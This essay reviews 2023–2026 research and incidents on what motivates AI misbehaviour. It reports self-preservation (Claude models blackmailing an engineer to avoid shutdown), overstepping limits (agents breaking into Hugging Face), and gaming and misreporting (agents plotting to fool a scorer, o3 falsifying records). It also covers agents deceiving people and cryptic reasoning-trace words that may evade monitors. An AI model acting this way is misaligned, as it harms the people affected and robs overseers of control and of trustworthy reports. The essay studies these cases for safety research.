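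The results on model size are much less clear. Larger language models were more consistent on easy questions but not on the hardest. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that finds the minimum of a mathematical function step by step. As these networks grew, their bias (systematic error) fell faster than their variance (inconsistent error), which suggests that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

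### The quarrel over "incoherence"

The essay *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that this definition has little to do with what people normally mean by incoherence. Under the definition, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of one millionth counts as almost completely incoherent, even though it hardly ever goes wrong, because nearly all of its error is variance. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent. The essay argues that a superintelligence that rarely makes mistakes is not reassuring just because those mistakes are scattered.

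The author also thinks the researchers gave too much weight to the results on size, since coherence stayed the same or improved in most of the experiments. The small networks in the valley test had a large bias because they lacked skill, and nothing suggests that they were aiming at a different place. The researchers had also argued that systems which pursue a fixed goal are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible systems, but the same is true of systems that write grammatical English, which companies have built.

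One of the researchers agreed with some of this, replying that "coherence" had been a confusing name, that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been more exact, and that they had overstated some of the implications, especially for superintelligence. Hägele and colleagues then revised their online summary, which now describes the relationship between intelligence and incoherence as inconsistent. They still think the findings are some evidence that future failures may look more like accidents.

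If a capable model had a settled wrong goal, and the test gave it a chance to act on that goal, we would expect it to make the same apparent mistake repeatedly. Scattered errors are therefore some evidence against such a goal, but they are weak evidence if the model has a reason to behave well in tests, or if its goal calls for varied behavior. For example, a perfect rock-paper-scissors player chooses at random in order to win.

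The measure is even less useful for detecting an inexpressible goal. It needs a right answer to measure errors against, and nobody has one for a goal that nobody can state. On the multiple-choice questions, the researchers also varied the worked examples that came before each question. If a model answered wrongly whenever those examples had some property that it cared about and no person could grasp, its errors would follow a strict rule. The method would still count them as variance, and so treat the goal as absent.

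### Ranking minds by how coherent they seem

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, had noticed this difficulty three years earlier. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed the "hot mess theory", that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, and tested it with the help of 14 scientists he knew. Four of them listed a total of 60 well-known AI models, people, other living things and institutions. Five sorted the list by intelligence, and six sorted it by coherence, meaning how well we could explain each one's behaviour as the pursuit of a single consistent set of goals. One person did two of these tasks, but nobody sorted the list by both qualities, and he didn't tell them his theory.

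Living creatures that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence, and the same was true of institutions and AI models. The scientists also judged AI models to be far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence.

Sohl-Dickstein calls this a pilot study, and it has obvious weaknesses. The scientists largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the question differently. At least one of them ranked every organisation above every individual for intelligence because they had no better way to compare them. Sohl-Dickstein also points out that a less coherent agent can still be more effective. If one mind has ten times the ability of another but directs half as large a share of it towards its goal, it will still achieve about five times as much.

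His most relevant caveat is that sensible actions look incoherent to people who don't understand them. Crows might be as coherent as sea anemones, but we understand less of what they do because they are cleverer. If that explains the result, the survey measured how well the scientists understood other minds. The ocean in *Solaris* would presumably rank near the bottom for coherence, whether it had an inexpressible goal or no goal.

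### Stories about AI in the training text

If models get many of their motives from human writing, what people have written about AI may matter. Much of that writing is about machines that lie, seize power and refuse to be switched off. Some researchers worry about *self-fulfilling misalignment*, in which a model learns from such writing how an AI is supposed to behave and then behaves that way.

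Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four versions of a fairly small language model from scratch. One learned from ordinary web text. For the second, they filtered out most discussion of AI and of sinister non-human minds such as the computer HAL 9000, replacing about 9 per cent of the pretraining documents. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus millions of invented documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved badly in one version's documents and well in the other's. These documents made up about 1 per cent of the total and included news articles, research papers, science fiction passages and film summaries.

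The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of dilemmas with two options, one of them misaligned. The invented documents had described situations similar to some of the dilemmas but not the others.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations in the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
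| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples had a much larger effect than removing bad ones. A model trained without text about AIs in such dilemmas may be unable to predict what a well-behaved one would do. The benefit also persisted after the later training that turns a model into an assistant. When the researchers instructed the finished models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the one trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned option 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the one trained on ordinary text.

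Surprisingly, after the same later training, the model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AIs did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour might make that behaviour easier to correct in later training. If so, just removing frightening stories from the training data might not help much.

The experiment has limits. The models were much less capable than the best ones, they only chose between two answers, and the researchers could afford to train only one of each version. The filter also removed fiction and serious discussion together, so we can't tell from the results how much of the effect came from fiction.

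The design couldn't identify an inexpressible goal, but it might detect signs of one. The researchers built the misaligned options around convergent instrumental goals, such as avoiding shutdown and gaining resources, so a model with a hidden long-term goal might well choose them, but so would a model that was only repeating the plot of a film. The rate at which models chose these options fell from 45 to 9 per cent when the researchers added descriptions of well-behaved AIs, which suggests that the models were mostly following the text they had been given.

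### Why Claude blackmailed people

In fictional test scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations in *Teaching Claude Why*. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded this behaviour, the rest of Claude's training might have done so, or safety training might not have covered such situations, leaving Claude to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining.

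They now favour the pretraining explanation, that Claude treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story usually does. In a related test, Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a different name, perhaps because the character it had learned in safety training then had less influence on its behaviour.

To test the idea further, Kutasov and colleagues had a model write stories about AIs that act in line with Claude's "constitution", Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave. Training on these stories substantially reduced misbehaviour, even though they weren't about blackmail or the other temptations in the tests. Training on a larger set of stories and other documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. Further reinforcement learning didn't undo the improvement.

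The news report *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* makes this sound more settled than it is. Stories about good AIs reduced the blackmail, but that doesn't prove that stories about bad ones had caused it. Kutasov and colleagues say only that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction. The filtering experiment is more direct evidence, and in it the small model still chose the misaligned option 31 per cent of the time after most of the discussion of AI had been filtered out.

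Training on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant resisting temptations very similar to those in the tests reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the transcripts also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Training seems to generalise better to new situations when a model learns the reasons for the right behaviour than when it sees only the behaviour. This fits Carlsmith's view that human concepts can shape a model's motives.

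These experiments are some evidence against the idea that an inexpressible goal caused the blackmail, though they weren't designed to look for one either. If Claude had been protecting a goal that no human could grasp, it would be odd for a collection of short stories to weaken its efforts so much. The remaining 19 per cent could in principle have a different cause, but the researchers expect that more stories would reduce it further.

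### Characters who resemble the assistant

Stories can affect a model even when they contain no AIs. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, on 6,000 short stories about one person helping another. In 100 of them, the person seeking help becomes rude, and the helper starts giving subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. Another model, playing the user, then chatted with the trained model about topics such as medicine, cooking and home safety. The trained model never gave harmful advice when the user stayed polite, but it did so in 16 per cent of conversations in which the user insulted it, compared with less than 1 per cent for a model trained only on the harmless stories.

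In one experiment, a model called Kimi-K2.6 picked up a preference from characters' body language. It was trained on stories in which the helpers gave good advice about spreadsheets but moved as though they disliked the work, and never said so. After this training, the model was less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks.

The models copied some characters more than others. In another set of stories, helpful characters started talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. The trained assistant mostly adopted the helpful characters' habit of talking about bees. It also copied characters from elite universities more than otherwise identical characters from less famous ones, so it may resemble people from elite universities more than its developers intended.

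Anyone who met this assistant without knowing about the stories would be baffled. If they asked it not to edit a paragraph, it would reply with a remark about how bees communicate. They might suspect a joke, a fault or an obscure purpose, and talking to it further might not help them much. The explanation is simple, but it is in the training data. The researchers studying the ocean in *Solaris* have nothing comparable to search.

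The same experiment shows why planted quirks tell us little about inexpressible goals. The researchers chose each quirk in advance and then checked for it, so they could find only what they were able to describe. A model might have picked up something else from the stories that nobody thought to measure.

People can also read too much humanity into a model. When developers train a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, it sometimes starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that in four models trained on insecure code, the answers became less evil as the questions moved further from the training data. The paper argues against the natural explanation that the model has taken on the character of a villain, since a villain should be about as villainous on any subject.

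When researchers instead told the original models to act evil, they found almost no such relationship on average, with a correlation of −0.08. But the correlation ranged from −0.66 in one model to +0.69 in another, which makes the contrast less clear. Still, if the argument is right, the models' malice depended mostly on how closely a question resembled the examples they had learned from. A person reading the answers would see a motive they understood, but the models might not have had it.

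## Finding the motive after a system behaves strangely

In most experiments on language models, researchers choose in advance what to look for. When a model in ordinary use behaves oddly, people have to work backwards from the behaviour, as the conspirators against Honest Annie did when they marked their accidents on a map. Two investigations of OpenAI's models in 2026, one into a harmless habit and the other into a serious break-in, went unusually far.

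### The goblins

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. A fault in a model often shows up as a sudden drop in a test score, which points to whatever the developers changed last. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that the creature metaphors spread gradually without such a drop, and that a single "little goblin" in an answer could seem charming.

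After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent, but nobody found this especially alarming.

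Mentions of the creatures increased again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where they appeared. ChatGPT users could choose a personality for the model, and the "Nerdy" one came with instructions to be playful and enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of goblins, which made goblins about 78 times as common in a Nerdy response as in any other. If the habit had just come from a trend on the internet, the mentions should have been spread more evenly across personalities.

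The instructions partly explained the goblins, but not why mentions of them became more common from one model to the next. OpenAI compared answers with and without creature words that the model had given to the same tasks during reinforcement learning. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to be higher for answers with creature words, which nobody had intended.

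OpenAI gave this reward only when the Nerdy personality was switched on, yet goblins also became more common without it, and by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI's explanation is a loop:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the playful answers that score well happen to mention goblins.
3. The model mentions goblins more often in its practice answers.
4. OpenAI uses some of those answers as examples for later training.
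5. The model learns from the examples to mention goblins more readily, whatever its personality.

When OpenAI searched the examples used to train GPT-5.5, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins and too many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

This explanation is convincing, though not quite proven. The most direct test would be to train the same model twice, with and without the reward, and OpenAI doesn't describe doing that. GPT-5.5 provided a partial test by accident. It never had a Nerdy personality, but its training began before anyone had found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 did. The loop, unlike the Nerdy instructions alone, can explain this. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, so if the goblins disappear, we won't know which change was responsible.

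The models do not seem to have had a goal of mentioning goblins. A model with that goal should sometimes give up something else to mention one, or find a way around an obstacle. OpenAI added an instruction against goblins to its coding agent, Codex, and reports no sign that GPT-5.5 tried to evade it. Like the termites' mounds in Brazil, the goblins were a by-product of a process with another purpose, in this case making a chatbot playful.

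Someone with access only to the conversations would have had much more trouble explaining the behavior. They would have seen an interest in goblins that grew over several generations of models and had no visible purpose, and they might reasonably have suspected an obscure one. OpenAI could find a more ordinary explanation because it had the training records.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI used a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit flaws in software. To pass a task, an agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag by exploiting one particular flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

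The first explanation, given in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, was that the agents wanted to steal the answers. The article also reported that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, wanted outside researchers to investigate the "motives" behind such incidents and how training had produced them. OpenAI then let two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, work at its offices for six days. They studied about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning traces, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another.

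Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) suggests a different main motive. Many of the tasks were impossible, because the flaw in question didn't give access to the flag. The agents soon found another way to produce the flags, but the research paper on ExploitGym had led them to believe that the scorer would check how they had got each flag and fail any agent that had cheated. They hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

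The agents were probably wrong about the scorer. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents could have got full marks by handing in the flags they already had. An observer who knew this, but didn't know what the agents believed, would have found the attack baffling. The case shows how a false belief can make the pursuit of an ordinary goal look mysterious.

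The investigators had an AI model label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could give more than one.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
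| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program in their task | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the model had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or other agents' records for about 30. The investigators didn't check these labels closely, and they note that the two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent may want another agent's records for reasons other than copying the answer. So the first explanation wasn't foolish, but it was incomplete.

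OpenAI's technical report still emphasises the search for solutions. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticises the company for quoting almost none of the models' reasoning, which makes its interpretation hard to check. In both accounts, though, the agents were trying to pass a test.

OpenAI also provides evidence that doesn't depend on what the agents wrote about their reasons. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was nearly fifty times as likely to come up as a solved one. OpenAI also found that cheating became more common during the models' training, which sometimes rewarded it. One agent, told to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, found a way to copy it and was rewarded.

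One coordinating agent hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs in its own test. When other agents looked and found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. The machine in the desert would likewise lose interest in its towers if it wanted them only as antennas and somebody gave it a better way to send a signal.

### Agents that gave up their own chances

Some agents deliberately risked or ended their own attempts to get information that could only help others. This is surprising if training had taught each agent to maximize its own score. They did so partly because many of the volunteers believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. One agent that still had a very large budget hesitated, and others urged it to go ahead. It eventually agreed, reasoning that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero".

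People disagree about the rest of the explanation. The blogger 1a3orn quotes a claim that no expert can say with confidence where the self-sacrifice came from, and responds that Noam Brown of OpenAI has described it as a natural result of training agents to cooperate. The LessWrong post *Reward sacrifice generalizes from cooperative multi-agent* proposes a similar hypothesis. *Liquid intelligence* suggests that the agents never learned a firm distinction between themselves and others, so we should think of the whole group as one fragmented agent, but it acknowledges that this is unproven. If so, "self-sacrifice" is a misleading description, because one part of an agent would be helping another part of the same agent.

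Other readers drew nearly opposite conclusions from the same material. Gizmodo's *How groupthink, altruism and peer pressure led OpenAI models* compares the agents to people swept up in a mob. In *How on earth did OpenAI train a model that is more loyal*, a reader on a forum for effective altruists sees an "inhumanly narrow" view of the world in which nothing matters except satisfying the grader. The agents' goals are ordinary in the first reading and alien in the second, but either can be stated in a sentence. Observing more of the same behaviour might not settle which reading is right, because Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone never determines what an agent wants.

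The agents' scruples were at least as strange as their goals. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, but most carried on. Yet when one agent considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to some data, another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first dropped the idea. The agent that objected had made two of the main discoveries behind the attack. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did. However, the investigators found much more reasoning about how to deceive the scorer than about how to deceive people, of which there was very little.

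There are reasons to be cautious about these findings. The records had gaps, and agents had altered parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts, although every alteration the investigators found was a small and obvious test. The transcripts were far too long for the investigators to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to read them. It made mistakes that they took some time to notice, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They can't rule out that it lied to them. METR's edition of the report also marks passages in the agents' reasoning that the investigators weren't sure how to interpret.

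The investigators also had no access to the unreleased model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, so they couldn't, for example, tell new copies how the scorer really worked and see whether the copies left Hugging Face alone. The result would be better evidence of motive than more transcripts.

### Agents at other companies

METR had already looked for motives more widely in February and March 2026, when it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its Frontier Risk Report. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task, or to appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

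This supports Carlsmith's impression that models have mostly misbehaved for recognisable reasons. The attack on Hugging Face a few months later also largely fits. The agents collected credentials and access, as instrumental convergence would predict, but apparently to pass a test that would soon be over.

### Odd words in reasoning traces

Investigators learned much of this from what the agents wrote as they worked, so the conclusions depend on those words meaning what they seem to mean. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that some models used peculiar words in their reasoning traces. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, words such as "marinade", "overshadow" and "vantage" appeared far more often than in ordinary web text. Readers could work out some words. "Watchers" often meant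 human overseers, and "fudge" seemed to go with breaking rules. Others kept changing meaning or appeared in cryptic phrases like "disclaim illusions".

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) tracked several of these words through the training of OpenAI's model o3. "Watchers" and "scoreboard" increasingly came to refer to whatever might be monitoring or grading the model from outside the scenario it was in. A later model, GPT-5, used "Redwood", the name of the safety group, for nearly anything to do with AI safety or testing. Finding such words took a lot of reading because they look ordinary, and an automatic search for "reward" would miss a passage about the "scoreboard".

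People learned what "watchers" meant from examples, much as students might learn a Saturnian's word by practising, so the concept was missing but could be learned. Words whose meaning never becomes stable are more puzzling. In the discussion *The unintelligibility is ours*, one participant compares the traces to phone notes that only their author could read, and another suggests that o3's style drifted because nothing pushed it to write like a person. Others point out that models from other companies write much more ordinary English, but disagree about whether developers trained them to.

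According to The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an interview with Bronson Schoen of Apollo, the strange vocabulary increased faster on tests of ability than on tests related to alignment. This is some evidence that it has little to do with secret goals, because if the words expressed purposes that English can't, we might expect them to appear most where a model's motives mattered most.

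A model's reasoning trace may not reveal its motive, even when the trace is in plain English. Schoen argues that a model's stated reason often fits several explanations that can't all be true. In one test, he and Nitishinskaya had o3 answer a survey in private and then send a copy of its answers to a safety board, which could refuse to give it new powers. Its traces included reasoning about whether anyone could check the copy, whether a hidden test might penalise a lie, and which answer would earn the most reward. They conclude that the reason for the model's misconduct in such cases can't simply be read from the trace.

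In another test, an early version of o3 falsified records in 95.2 per cent of attempts, and the released version did so in 0.7 per cent. Reasoning about grading and oversight fell over the same period from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model acquired better motives or learned to stop writing down the old ones.

Barez, Wu and colleagues argue more generally in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025) that written reasoning can misrepresent how a model reached its answer. METR is more hopeful about hard tasks, because the most capable models it studied couldn't reason at length without writing out their steps. If so, reasoning traces from an attack that took days should be better evidence of motive than a sentence or two about a quick choice.

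### What AI researchers expected

In a 2023 survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers whether users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the "true reasons" for a system's choices. They defined this as the AI correctly explaining its internal decision-making in a way people could understand. Of the 912 who answered, 20 per cent thought this more likely than not. The median answer was "unlikely", meaning a chance of 10 to 40 per cent.

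So far the two cases suggest that this pessimism was reasonable. OpenAI found a probable reason for the goblins by comparing training records, which users don't have, rather than by asking the model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote a great deal about their reasons, but only investigators with special access could read it. However, the researchers were asked about explanations from the AI itself. They might have been more optimistic if asked whether a developer could work out the reasons afterwards.

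About 82 per cent of respondents also thought it likely or very likely that at least some of the leading AI systems of 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. The median respondent gave an even chance that people could trust some of those systems to explain their actions accurately. These answers are educated guesses from the 15 per cent of people contacted who took part, and Grace and colleagues warn that experts in AI aren't necessarily good at forecasting.

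### Motives that nobody logs

Nearly all the motives in these investigations are easy to recognise, but this may be partly because people record the motives they recognise. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. METR took 18 from its own tests, choosing those that seemed most interesting in a quick review of more than 100 instances of cheating. Another 21 came from Anthropic's published reports on its models, so the list partly reflects which companies publish such reports. METR can't rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose.

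The categories investigators use can also affect what motive they find. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes sorting the causes of incidents into three types: those in the system (such as its training data), those in its circumstances (such as a malicious instruction), and "cognitive" ones (such as misunderstanding a request). Investigators using these categories might well record that an agent misunderstood a request when it had a goal that no human concept captured.

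Suppose agents misbehave 1,000 times, 900 times for motives people would recognise and 100 times for motives they wouldn't. If people log half of the first group but only 5 per cent of the second, the log will contain 450 recognisable cases and five strange ones. Strange motives would then make up about 1 per cent of the log, although they caused 10 per cent of the misbehaviour. Nobody knows the real rates, so we can't correct for this, but a log without strange motives is weaker evidence of their absence than it looks.

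Even ordinary motives can go unnoticed when nobody is looking for them. OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another messages during training since May 2026, two months before the attack, and the company says it became better at finding such behaviour "with the benefit of hindsight". The outside investigators ran twelve searches of the transcripts, each for a behaviour they could describe, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. One of their earlier searches for deception had missed the altered transcripts.

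The problem is probably smaller when the consequences are large. Somebody would have investigated a break-in at Hugging Face whatever the agents wanted. A habit with small effects can last much longer, and the goblins were discovered partly because a researcher happened to notice a word that is easy to count. If the models had instead acquired a faint preference for a property that has no name, nobody would have known to add it to the list of tics.

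OpenAI now plans audits for kinds of failure that its existing tests don't cover. Recording how often no explanation fits would also help. The published labels for the 100 agents that joined the attack include no category for reasons the labelling model couldn't identify.
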